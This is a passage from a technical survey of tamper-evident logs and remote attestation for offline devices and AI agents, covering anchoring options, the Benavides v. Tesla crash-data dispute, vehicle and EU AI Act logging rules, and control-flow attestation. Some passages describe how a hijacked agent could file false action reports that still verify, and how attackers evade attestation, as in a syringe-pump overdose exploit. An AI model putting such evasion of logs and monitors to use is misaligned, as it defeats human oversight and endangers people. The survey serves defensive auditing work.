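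PunkGo also slows down as its log grows, because it reloads every stored fingerprint for each new action. At 10,000 entries, producing a proof took 19 milliseconds, and a test with 100,000 was impractical. PunkGo is fast enough for an assistant that takes a few hundred or a few thousand actions a day, the volume Zhang expects, but not for a device that logs an event every second.

### Where to keep the anchor

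The anchor can be in a security chip on the device, with an outside witness, in a transparency log or on a public blockchain. For a device that is often offline, these options differ mainly in the following ways.

| Location | While the device is offline | Whom the auditor has to trust | If the device is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip | new anchors possible | the chip's maker | the anchor is lost too |
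| Outside witness | no new anchors | the witness | earlier anchors survive |
| Transparency log | no new anchors | the log's operator, whom others can check | earlier anchors survive if others hold copies |
| Public blockchain | no new anchors | no single party, but the chain has to keep running | earlier anchors survive |

#### A security chip

A chip can store or sign the log's latest fingerprint without a connection, so the window for undetected changes can stay short even on a long flight. It also makes it harder for a dishonest owner to alter the log unnoticed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and a hardware record to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. The operator's log is needed to explain who authorised what, while the hardware record verifies the identity of the platform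 that wrote the log.

But a separate chip adds cost, and many small devices don't have one. Shepherd and colleagues used an isolated part of the main processor instead, which meant giving up strong protection against physical tampering. In their tests, they stored the encrypted log in the ordinary file system, where an intruder could still delete it.

#### An outside witness

In *Accountability of Things*, Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) design a witness for devices with unreliable connections. The device sends only the time and fingerprint of each entry, singly or in batches, to a notary such as the manufacturer or a regulator. Each hour the notary builds a tree from the fingerprints, publishes the root, and keeps about 8 KB per device, regardless of the number of entries. Most of this is 4,096 short check values, one for each 0.9 seconds of the hour, so an auditor who detects a change to the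 log can also tell when the altered entries date from.

The device only has to compute two hashes per entry and store one value. That value also protects entries the device has not yet sent. At the start of each hour, the device picks a random number, sends it to the notary, and begins a hash chain from it, overwriting the old value with each new entry. An intruder finds only the current value, so they cannot alter earlier entries or drop the newest ones without the notary noticing when the device next reports. This closes the truncation gap in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

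The scheme has trouble with long outages. If the device is offline at the start of the hour, it has to keep the random number, and an intruder could find it and rebuild the chain. One solution is to encrypt the number with the notary's public key so that the device can store it but not read it, as Schneier and Kelsey do with their starting key. The design also assumes that all clocks agree to within seconds, which is not true of devices that lose track of time when they sleep.

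Other devices can act as witnesses too. When two devices interact, Koisser and Sadeghi's notary can give one of them a receipt, an inclusion proof for the other's log entry. In the door example, the lock could hold a receipt for the phone's record of the command, and the receipt would still be valid if someone wiped the phone. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that devices exchange current fingerprints and each record the other's in its own log. Drones in a swarm could do this by radio, without an internet connection. To rewrite one drone's log unnoticed, someone would then have to alter its neighbours' logs as well.

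#### Transparency logs and blockchains

A witness might collude with the device's owner or go out of business. A transparency log reduces these risks by making the witness's records public, in a Merkle tree that anyone can check. Browsers and website owners already rely on such logs to expose improperly issued web certificates. If the log's operator showed different versions to different people, those people could find out by comparing root hashes, but Zhang points out that at least two independent checkers must actually make the comparison.

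A public blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together without a single operator. For each batch of events, *Agent Flight Recorder* stores a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root on the blockchain. At 100 events per batch, anchoring 100,000 events costs about $2.30 on a cheaper secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. These estimates combine work measured on a test network with assumptions of typical fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500.

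For a device that produces 100,000 events a day, the cheaper option costs about $840 a year, which is a lot for a sensor or a household robot. Batches of 1,000 events would cut this to $84 but leave events unanchored for up to about 14 minutes. Preparing and signing an anchor took about 26 milliseconds on the Apple computer, as long as ten autopilot loops, so a drone might leave this work to a server.

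The designers see a good case for blockchains only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral witness beforehand. If they have, a transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler. But accidents often involve strangers who have made no such agreement, such as a drone operator and a householder whose garage the drone hit. A regulator could solve this much more cheaply than a blockchain by naming a witness in advance.

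A blockchain also doesn't shorten the time an offline device's log can be changed before it is anchored, and it holds only fingerprints of the log. If a drone sinks with the only copy of its log, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what was in it. An operator could also delay anchoring to leave time for changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests watching for irregular anchors, but a device with poor coverage will produce them even when nobody is delaying them.

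For most devices that are often offline, the most practical approach is to combine evolving keys on the device with an outside witness. The keys protect entries during an outage, and the witness makes later changes to them detectable once the device reconnects. A security chip is worth adding where the owner might want to change the log.

### Missing entries

All of these methods protect entries once they reach the log, but none ensures that every event gets there. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, a drone's standard logging tool dropped events because the memory card was too slow. A hash chain over the surviving events would still have passed verification. Numbering events as they occur, before they wait for storage, would at least reveal such losses as gaps in the numbers.

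Numbering does not help when an action bypasses the recorder, as when a compromised program switches on a motor directly. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Because each batch of events refers to the one before, the system can show that a whole batch is missing, but not that an event never entered its batch. The paper suggests running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove which program it runs, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

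Some systems, such as PunkGo, deliberately leave refused actions out of the log. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. Zhang argues that the budget limits how often an agent can probe its boundaries, and that logging refusals could be an option. But repeated attempts at unauthorised actions may be an auditor's best early sign that an agent has gone wrong or been hijacked.

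### False entries

PunkGo also shows how a protected entry can be false. The agent runs commands itself and then reports the results, and PunkGo checks only that each report has the right format. A hijacked agent could delete one file and report that it had deleted another, and the false report would receive a valid proof.

The problem is worse when an attacker controls the whole device. From then on, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, the device will write whatever the attacker wants. It will also compute valid tags for these entries and send their fingerprints to the witness on time. Independent records can sometimes reveal that the log was falsified, for instance when a lock's log shows an opening missing from the phone's log.

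An auditor can rely on entries from before a break-in if the device had already erased the keys for those entries or anchored them by then. But the log may not show when the break-in happened. Crosby and Wallach's threat model assumes that nobody knows when a logger stopped being trustworthy. If investigators know only that the compromise happened in March, they have to treat every entry from March 1 onward as suspect, even though all of them pass verification.

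## Who holds the log, and what does the law require?

Even a log that passes every check is useless to an investigator who cannot obtain it. Whoever holds the log decides, at least at first, who sees it, and the holder may have caused the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the victims' lawyers spent more than a year trying to obtain a recording that Tesla had received within minutes of the crash.

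### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the parked car. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

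After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its camera images and other data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company over the mobile network. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and what it planned to do. McGee's car uploaded its snapshot right after the crash, and Tesla's system confirmed its arrival, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely do, marking it for deletion. Unlinked data stays in memory until something overwrites it, but an ordinary search no longer finds it.

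David Riso, who investigated the crash for the Florida Highway Patrol, asked Tesla for the data in May 2019. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* quotes his testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what his letter should ask for. Riso received call logs, the owner's manual and other material, but not the snapshot.

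In June he took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, one that ran the car's central screen and one that ran Autopilot. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on was risky because it could have started a software update and overwritten the snapshot.

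The family sued in 2021 and began requesting the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's search. The company found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It then searched for the snapshot by the Autopilot computer's identification number and by the trip's number, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no more data.

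That August the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected that this could destroy the evidence. The plaintiffs' team worked from a forensic copy of the computer's memory instead, and within minutes the hacker found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. The records also included the file's fingerprint and its location on Tesla's server, Electrek reports.

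A video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds.

### Tesla's account and the verdict

Tesla admitted it had held the data from the beginning but said its failure to find the data was an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide the snapshot, because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

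In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and analysing the snapshot. She found too little evidence that the company had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, so Electrek's accusation that Tesla lied goes further than the court did.

Reports conflict about what happened to the copy on Tesla's server. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the untouched file, along with logs showing how long it had been on the server.

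Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) dates the $243 million jury verdict against Tesla to 1 August 2025. The jury assigned the company 33% of the blame. The sum consists of $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing in part that the evidence about its handling of the data had turned the jury against it. Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that on 9 November Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict, on the grounds that McGee's recklessness caused the crash.

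The two sides still disagreed about who was to blame after the data was recovered. Tesla pointed out that the car had given McGee one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer found that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot stayed on and never told McGee to take over immediately. Both findings can be true, and a jury still had to decide whether the car should have done more. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. Tesla says the car detected them there for the final 20 seconds, while the plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that the snapshot showed the opposite.

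### What a tamper-evident log would have changed

If the car had sent an independent witness a fingerprint of the snapshot and a receipt signed by Tesla's server right after the crash, the receipt would have disproved Tesla's conclusion that the car never sent the file. The plaintiffs could have produced the receipt on the first day of the lawsuit. Anyone who later found a copy of the snapshot could also have checked that it matched the fingerprint.

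The fingerprint recovered from the Autopilot computer partly served this purpose, but it was stored on the same machine as the snapshot and was made with SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same fingerprint.

If the police had thrown the Autopilot computer away and Tesla had deleted its copy, no one could have recovered the snapshot from the fingerprint. Tamper evidence also would not have fixed Tesla's failed search or widened the request in Riso's letter.

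The case depended on a second copy of the data that Tesla did not control, and on someone who could read it. Other cases may lack either one. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, has seen an insurer sell a wrecked car for salvage and its parts end up all over North America. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard holds a second set of data, which is in a proprietary format and "super painful" to extract.

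Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today. Tighter access can protect a log against tampering, but it can also leave only the manufacturer able to read it, in which case outsiders need a legal right to the data.

### Recording rules for automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first international rule to require such a recorder. It covers cars that can stay in their lane on a motorway while the driver stops watching the road. The recorder must log collisions and each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the second.

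The regulation leaves rules on access to the log to national and regional law. When the memory is full, new entries may replace the oldest ones. Manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation, including deletion, but can choose how. A locked memory chip might satisfy an approval authority without letting outsiders check the log themselves.

China also requires a recorder in vehicles with automated driving systems, under the mandatory national standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

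The UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation, which extends to fully driverless vehicles, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December. It cannot enter into force before late January 2027, because a legal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months to block the text, which the UN received on 28 July. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

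Vehicles approved under it must carry a data storage system. According to a summary of the April 2026 guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes papers on vehicle regulation, the system records when automated driving starts and stops, as under Regulation 157. It also records when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for and how it responds when something goes wrong. Around a collision or other trigger, it stores a continuous series of measurements, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information.

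A correction proposed the same month requires images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. Compressed video from a typical camera runs at 36 Mbit/s, so those 14 seconds take up about 63 MB, which is little storage for a car.

In the Florida crash, 7 seconds of images would have covered about the last 640 feet, far more than the distance at which the car detected the parked vehicle. They would not have covered the 75 seconds in which Tesla says the car warned McGee. An investigator would have to find those warnings in the list of timed events, and the manufacturer may not have been required to record them.

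In May this year, the working group was planning a document to explain what "readily accessible" data means, which matters to anyone in the position of the Benavides family. In March, it had not yet settled what counts as a near miss. A vehicle that narrowly avoids a pedestrian may therefore keep no detailed record, although records of these events would help an auditor spot a problem before anyone gets hurt.

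None of these rules would have covered McGee's car, because Autopilot assisted a driver who remained responsible. The same working group is developing new requirements for crash recorders that would include data from driver-assistance systems, with that stage scheduled for March 2027. The group chose ten readings a second over two, as regulators wanted, although manufacturers objected to the burden. At 62 mph, a car travels 2.8 metres between readings at ten a second and 14 metres at two a second.

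### The logging articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general logging duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, rather than listing the events that one kind of machine must record. Its logging articles don't apply directly to most cars and drones, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws, but they do cover other edge devices, such as a camera that identifies people at a distance or a controller that keeps a water supply safe.

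Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people recognise when the system is becoming dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. The Act specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has to work out which events qualify.

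Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls. If a robot stores its log on its own memory card and the provider never receives a copy, the deployer is responsible for keeping it.

National authorities can demand the logs from a provider if they give reasons. The logging articles don't give an injured person the same right. They also don't require logs to be tamper-evident, so a text file that its owner can edit might comply. The Act's separate security requirements deal with outsiders who attack the system, and are less useful against an owner who alters the log.

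A six-month retention period can be too short for a dispute. The Benavides family first requested the crash data four years after the accident. At 51 MB a day, the log of the agent with 100,000 daily events would reach about 9 GB in six months, which is still manageable for a phone.

The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, which is the date Zhang gives. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Older guides may therefore give an outdated date.

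### Agents on personal hardware

These duties are based on the assumption that a company supplies the system and someone else uses it. Zhang argues that this assumption fails when people run agents on their own computers, because the same person is provider, deployer and overseer, and no company has to hold a log. If the agent does harm, that person may hold the only record and also have the most reason to change it.

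The legal gap is probably wider than Zhang suggests. An agent that reads email and unlocks a door at home is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 12 probably doesn't apply. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, so someone who runs such an agent at home may have no duty to log anything.

In the door example, suppose a burglar walked in during the ten minutes when the lock was open, and Ana's insurer asks for the agent's log. Ana could have deleted it the day before without breaking the AI Act, and on her own phone she could also have altered it. Zhang treats a verifiable log as the owner's right and gives the owner a tool to keep one. This helps Ana if she wants to prove that the lock tool turned 60 seconds into 600. It doesn't help a neighbour whose bicycle the burglar also took, because Ana has no duty to switch on the logging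 tool or show anyone the log.

Other companies may also have relevant records. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, its provider may have the text of the email and the model's proposal to open the door for 60 seconds. The lock's manufacturer may have the command the lock received. Comparing the two could reveal the error without Ana's log, as long as both companies kept their records and agreed to release them. If the model runs entirely on the phone, there is no cloud provider's record to compare.

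Extending the high-risk rules to every home assistant would put duties meant for companies on private people. It seems more practical to require the makers of devices that can cause physical harm, such as locks and drones, to store a protected record of the commands the devices carry out. The record would not include the agent's reasons, but the neighbour would at least learn that someone's agent had opened the door for ten minutes.

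### Reading three events out of a thousand

Privacy is the strongest argument against compulsory logs on personal devices. A log detailed enough to show why an agent unlocked the door also shows whose emails the agent read and when the house was empty. Vehicle data can be just as revealing. The memory card that Koopman describes may hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, so an investigator who needs a few seconds of it could end up with records of years of journeys.

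Encrypting the log with one key doesn't solve this, because an auditor who receives the key can read everything. A better method is to encrypt each event with its own key, derived from a parent key K and the event's number. For event 402,

k₄₀₂ = MAC(K, 402).

If an auditor needs events 401, 402 and 415 out of a thousand, the owner hands over those three keys and nothing else. The auditor cannot work back from them to K, nor derive the keys of the other 997 events. To prove that the three events belong to the log, the owner adds an inclusion proof for each. A Merkle tree for a thousand entries has ten levels, so each proof takes 320 bytes. With events of 512 bytes and keys of 32, the whole package is

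3 × (512 + 32 + 320) = 2,592 bytes,

which a link of 1 kbit/s can carry in about 21 seconds.

The tree should contain hashes of the encrypted events. If it contained hashes of the plain text, an auditor could guess a short entry such as "front door unlocked, 14:02", hash it and check for a match. Even with encryption, the number of events and when the device anchored them can show when somebody was at home.

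All of this protection depends on the parent key, K. Anyone who seizes K, whether a thief with the phone or the police with a warrant, can compute all thousand keys. The owner can split K between two people so that neither can use it alone, but a court could order both to hand over their halves. Alternatively, the device could choose a random key for every event. A thousand keys take only 32 KB. Destroying one makes its event permanently unreadable while the Merkle tree stays valid, which is useful when someone has a right to have their data deleted. But anyone who seizes the stored keys can read every event whose key has not been destroyed.

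Selective disclosure also lets the owner mislead the auditor. An owner who chooses which three events to reveal can leave out the email that started the sequence, much as Riso's letter produced call logs instead of the snapshot. It is safer for the auditor to choose, for instance by requesting every event in the five minutes before the door opened. This requires leaving event numbers, times and broad categories unencrypted, which reduces the privacy that the separate keys were meant to protect.

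## How can a distant auditor know what program ran?

In the door example, the phone's log lists lock tool 1.4 as the program that sent the command, along with its fingerprint. But the phone computed that fingerprint itself, so someone who had swapped the lock tool for an altered copy could also have made the phone log the original's fingerprint. An auditor who cannot visit the device needs evidence about its software that the same software cannot forge.

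Such evidence must come from a root of trust, a small protected part of the device that still behaves correctly when the device's other software is compromised. On phones and newer microcontrollers, the root of trust is usually a program inside the trusted execution environment. Simpler chips need extra circuitry to guard the key and the code that uses it.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, the verifier checks which software a distant device holds. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, break the exchange into four steps:

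1. The verifier sends a challenge, a number it has never used before.
2. The root of trust measures the program memory together with the challenge, using a key that no other software on the device can read.
3. The device sends the resulting report to the verifier.
4. The verifier compares the report with the value it expects.

With an authentication code, the measurement is

report = MAC(key, program memory, challenge).

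Because the challenge is new each time, an infected device cannot reply with a report it saved while it was still clean. The verifier needs a copy of every approved version of the software to know what report to expect.

Some early schemes relied on exact timing instead of protected hardware. Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes note in *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) that these schemes need a predictable connection, such as a cable, between the device and the verifier. They therefore can't be used for a drone on a mobile network.

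Attestation can also miss malware that arrives after one check and deletes itself before the next. The age of the evidence matters most when a vehicle is about to act. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment, requires evidence to be valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline that depends on the vehicle's situation. In the study, the interval between attestations mattered about as much as the delay in reaching a decision, and an operator can change the interval without new hardware.

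### An attack that changes no code

Even a perfectly timed check of the program memory misses attacks that reuse the installed code. The usual example is an open-source syringe pump, which uses a small motor to push a set dose of medicine out of a syringe. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) demonstrates an attack on a simplified version that takes commands over a network, for instance from a remote physician.

One function in the pump's program copies each incoming command into a small area of memory. The device stores the return address, which is where the program should continue when the function ends, close to that area. An attacker sends a command that is too long for the area and overwrites the return address. The new address points to the instruction that starts the injection, just past the safety check on the dose. When the function ends, the pump jumps there, skips the check and may give the patient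 an overdose.

Every instruction the pump ran came from its manufacturer. The program memory has not changed, so its fingerprint is correct and the pump passes attestation. In *C-FLAT*, Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) write that attackers can make a device do almost anything by chaining together many short pieces of its own code.

### Proof that a function ran

Attestation also says nothing about where a device's data came from. A temperature sensor can hold the right program and still send a reading that some other program on it made up. Proof of execution ties an output to a completed run of one particular function. The verifier names the function in its challenge, the root of trust starts it, and if it runs from beginning to end the root of trust computes

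proof = MAC(key, function's code, output, challenge).

In the first versions, the root of trust suspended every other program before it started the function, and produced no proof if anything interrupted the function. It did this because small microcontrollers often run all their programs in one shared memory. A malicious program that took control of the processor partway through could alter a reading and then let the function finish normally.

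But a device with deadlines can't block everything else while the function runs. If the function took 50 milliseconds, an autopilot that corrects the aircraft 400 times a second would miss 20 corrections. A later design let the function respond to its own interrupts, such as a signal that new sensor data had arrived, but still blocked other programs' interrupts.

PEARTS, Joia Neto and colleagues' system, removes this restriction. It works with unmodified FreeRTOS, a common operating system for microcontrollers that switches between tasks so that urgent ones run on time. PEARTS puts the function's code and data in a region of memory that the root of trust can lock and unlock. When FreeRTOS switches to another task, the root of trust locks the region and any sensors or motors the function is using.

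If another task tries to use a locked resource, the processor alerts the root of trust, which records the attempt and then allows it, since the access might be urgent. The root of trust also times every switch with a clock that no other software can set. If the function asks to sleep for ten seconds and the operating system wakes it after three, the report shows the difference. The verifier trusts the output only if the report is authentic, records no interference and shows acceptable pauses.

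The researchers tested PEARTS on a Cortex-M33 microcontroller running at 110 MHz, with eight small programs that included a syringe pump, a GPS reader and a Geiger counter. When a task ran alone, proving its execution with PEARTS made it take 10.6% to 19.8% longer. With eight other tasks on the processor, the slowdown ranged from 11.6% to 26.8% and was largest for the Geiger counter. Preparing a proof took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and producing the report took at most about 0.14 milliseconds. The logs of switches and interference took up 84 to 244 bytes, though a longer run would produce longer logs.

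These timings are for an authentication code. A proof meant to settle a dispute would need a digital signature, which takes longer.

PEARTS detects interference but doesn't prevent it. A compromised operating system could touch the locked memory during every run, and the verifier would learn why each proof failed but never receive one it could accept. The proven function also must not take data from other tasks, because they could supply false values. This is a problem for a drone, whose obstacle-avoidance code normally gets the aircraft's position from another task, so a useful proof would have to cover both. If the function itself has a flaw like the syringe pump's, an attacker can divert its execution while the proof remains valid.

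### Recording the path through the program

Control-flow attestation deals with such diversions by recording the order in which the program's parts ran. C-FLAT, the system of Abera and colleagues, divides a program into blocks, each ending in a branch, which is an instruction that can send the processor to another part of the program. Whenever the processor leaves a block, the root of trust updates a running fingerprint:

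new fingerprint = hash(old fingerprint, block's number).

The fingerprint of a run is built like the hash chain of a log, with blocks of code in place of log entries. When the run ends, the root of trust signs the fingerprint together with the verifier's challenge. The verifier has already computed the fingerprints of all legitimate paths, and a run that skipped the safety check matches none of them.

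Running a loop 200 times gives a different fingerprint from running it 201 times, so the verifier's list would become enormous if it had to cover every possible count. C-FLAT therefore fingerprints each pass through a loop separately and counts how many times each fingerprint occurred.

In the syringe pump, this count reveals the dose. Suppose the motor's loop runs 100 times per millilitre and the physician orders 2 millilitres. If an attacker changes the stored quantity to 5 millilitres, the program still follows its normal path, but the report shows 500 rounds instead of 200. A simpler defence that only checks whether each jump is permitted would miss this attack. The verifier needs the physician's order to detect the change.

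When Abera and colleagues ran the pump's program on a Raspberry Pi 2, the path's fingerprint was the same for every quantity, but the loop counts differed. The program had only 13,000 instructions, and the fingerprints and counts took at most 1,527 bytes.

For larger programs, nobody can list every legitimate path in advance. A single fingerprint also cannot show which path an attack took, only that the path was not on the list. Most newer designs therefore log the destination of each branch, which takes a lot of space. A 2 KB log holds 512 four-byte addresses, so a program that branches 100,000 times a second fills it in about 5 milliseconds.

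Tyler and colleagues shrink these logs with a method in which the verifier analyzes earlier logs and sends the device a compact code for the expected values. Addresses in a small program often begin with the same digits, so the device writes those digits once and then only the endings. Frequent values get the shortest codes. The method cut log size by up to 90.1%, and by up to 99.7% when combined with an earlier method that replaces expected stretches of the path with short symbols. The verifier can still reconstruct the complete path.

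Some recent processors reduce the overhead of catching diversions. *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature of new Arm microcontrollers that attaches a code to each return address and checks it before the jump. The system includes failed checks in its attestation reports and slowed two sets of test programs by an average of 1.1% and 4.7%. At the time, only two Arm Cortex-M processors, the M85 and the M52, had the feature. The system would also miss the altered dose, because a loop can run too many times without any forged address.

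A related technique for the M85 records the path without a slow switch into the trusted execution environment at every branch. It computes the running fingerprint in the ordinary part of the processor and stores it in two registers that no other code may use.

### Guaranteed delivery and its price

The verifier gets the evidence described so far only if the device sends it. An attacker who controls the device can discard the log, and although a missing report is a reason for suspicion, it doesn't show how the attacker got in. Control-flow auditing guarantees that the log arrives as long as the connection eventually works. In ACFA, the first such design, extra circuitry stops the program when the log is full and gives the root of trust control of the processor. The root of trust sends the log and keeps control until the verifier confirms that it has received and accepted the log. If the log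 shows an attack, the verifier can have the root of trust reset the device, shut it down or update its software.

The device does nothing useful while it waits. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026), in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*, reduce the wait with a design called CARAMEL, which divides the log's memory into two halves and gives the root of trust its own communication port. When one half is full, the root of trust authenticates it and the port sends it off, while the program resumes and fills the other half.

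The researchers ran four programs, including the syringe pump and a small rover's motor control, with a 100-millisecond round trip to the verifier. The table compares the running times with those under ordinary control-flow attestation, which does not guarantee delivery. The last column shows their measure of processor use, which compares the time spent on the program with that spent on auditing.

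| Design | Memory for the log | Added running time | Gain in processor use over ACFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9–70.9% | – |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8–41.3% | 7.4–65.0% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5–22.6% | 35.6–150% |

The fairest comparison is between the two designs with 2 KB logs, since the researchers did not test ACFA with the larger log. CARAMEL still removes a good part of the delay at that size, but it needs more circuitry. Compared with the unmodified microcontroller, the prototype used 4.5% more lookup tables, which carry out the chip's logic, and 17.2% more flip-flops, which each store one bit. The prototype ran on a reprogrammable chip, so manufacturers would have to build the design into new processors, and owners could not add it to devices they already have.

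If the verifier doesn't reply, CARAMEL stops the program once both halves of the log are full. The root of trust then takes over the processor and keeps resending until it receives an authentic reply. A slow connection can also stall the program without any attack. At 1 kbit/s, sending half of a 2 KB log takes about 8 seconds, and a program that fills the other half sooner has to wait.

Guaranteeing that evidence is delivered can therefore make the device unavailable, and an attacker can keep the program stopped by jamming the link. A soil sensor can safely wait for an hour, but a drone will crash if its flight controller stops, and a patient may miss medicine if a pump stops. A designer could let the program resume after a maximum wait, but an attacker could then jam the link for that long, and the compromised program would run again with no guarantee that the evidence survives. For a drone,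 it seems safer to let the flight controller run without waiting and require guaranteed delivery only for a separate processor that can safely stop, such as one that handles the camera.

C-FLAT, PEARTS and CARAMEL protect against someone who breaks in over the network, but all three exclude physical attacks, such as an owner or thief opening the case and extracting the key from the chip.

### Attesting a whole flight

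A verifier can request a report from a pump for each injection, but a drone may fly for an hour without receiving a command. In *ARI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to attest entire missions. They found that ArduCopter, a widely used drone autopilot, produces more than 3.1 million control-flow events a second. Recording them all with earlier methods increased the running time by 522%, enough to keep the drone from flying.

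ARI divides the autopilot's software into isolated compartments, so that a fault in one cannot spread unnoticed to another. The developer marks some compartments as critical, such as the one that keeps the aircraft level. ARI records every move between compartments and its time, but it records the path the program takes only inside critical compartments. With the levelling code marked as critical, the slowdown was 10.7% under one way of dividing the software and 17.2% under another, the highest for ArduCopter in the main tests.

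The researchers also timed 22 of the autopilot's tasks on a real drone, using the slower division. Each task's average time was within its limit, but individual runs could still have been late, and even rare delays could matter for a flight controller.

The recorded times reveal attacks that a list of branches would miss. In one, an attacker jams GPS reception on and off, so a minor task sometimes finishes early and the task that steers the drone starts at irregular times. This can make the drone unstable. When the researchers simulated the jamming in software, ARI's records clearly showed the irregular timing.

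The faster configuration produced a 0.39 GB log for an hour's flight, compared with 1.16 GB for a full record. A verifier needed at most about 10 minutes to check an hour of flight. ARI can store its log on board and send it after landing, so a lost connection never stops the drone, but the log could be lost if the drone crashes at sea. The developer's choice of critical compartments also limits what an investigator can find out later. If the camera software is not in a critical compartment, the log will show when that software called the flight controller but not what it did before the call.

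A check after landing also comes too late to prevent harm. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the autopilot run a quick, partial check of its own execution path during the flight and leaves the complete check to the distant verifier. In tests on the autopilots of robotic vehicles, the slowdown stayed within real-time limits.

### Learned agents can take the same path to a good or a bad decision

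A fixed control program decides by branching, so a log of its branches is close to a log of its decisions. A learned robot policy instead combines sensor readings with its weights, the numbers set by training, mostly by multiplying and adding in loops that usually run the same number of times whatever the readings are. A drone can run the same instructions in the same order whether it steers around a cable or into it, because the choice depends on the weights and the input.

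Abera and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for ordinary programs. An attacker can change only the data a program handles, for instance to make it send out a secret key instead of a harmless file, and leave its execution path intact. The researchers exclude such attacks from the scope of C-FLAT. Data-flow attestation, which the survey *SoK* (2024) describes as the counterpart to control-flow attestation, also checks the integrity of the data. It might show that the camera's image reached the neural network unaltered, but it could not show that the network's output was correct.

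*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) reports that recording a program's path adds the most overhead for programs that branch constantly, such as a Python interpreter and a chess engine, and little for numerical programs that repeat a few simple loops. Neural networks resemble the numerical programs, so recording their paths should add little overhead, but an auditor would also learn little from them.

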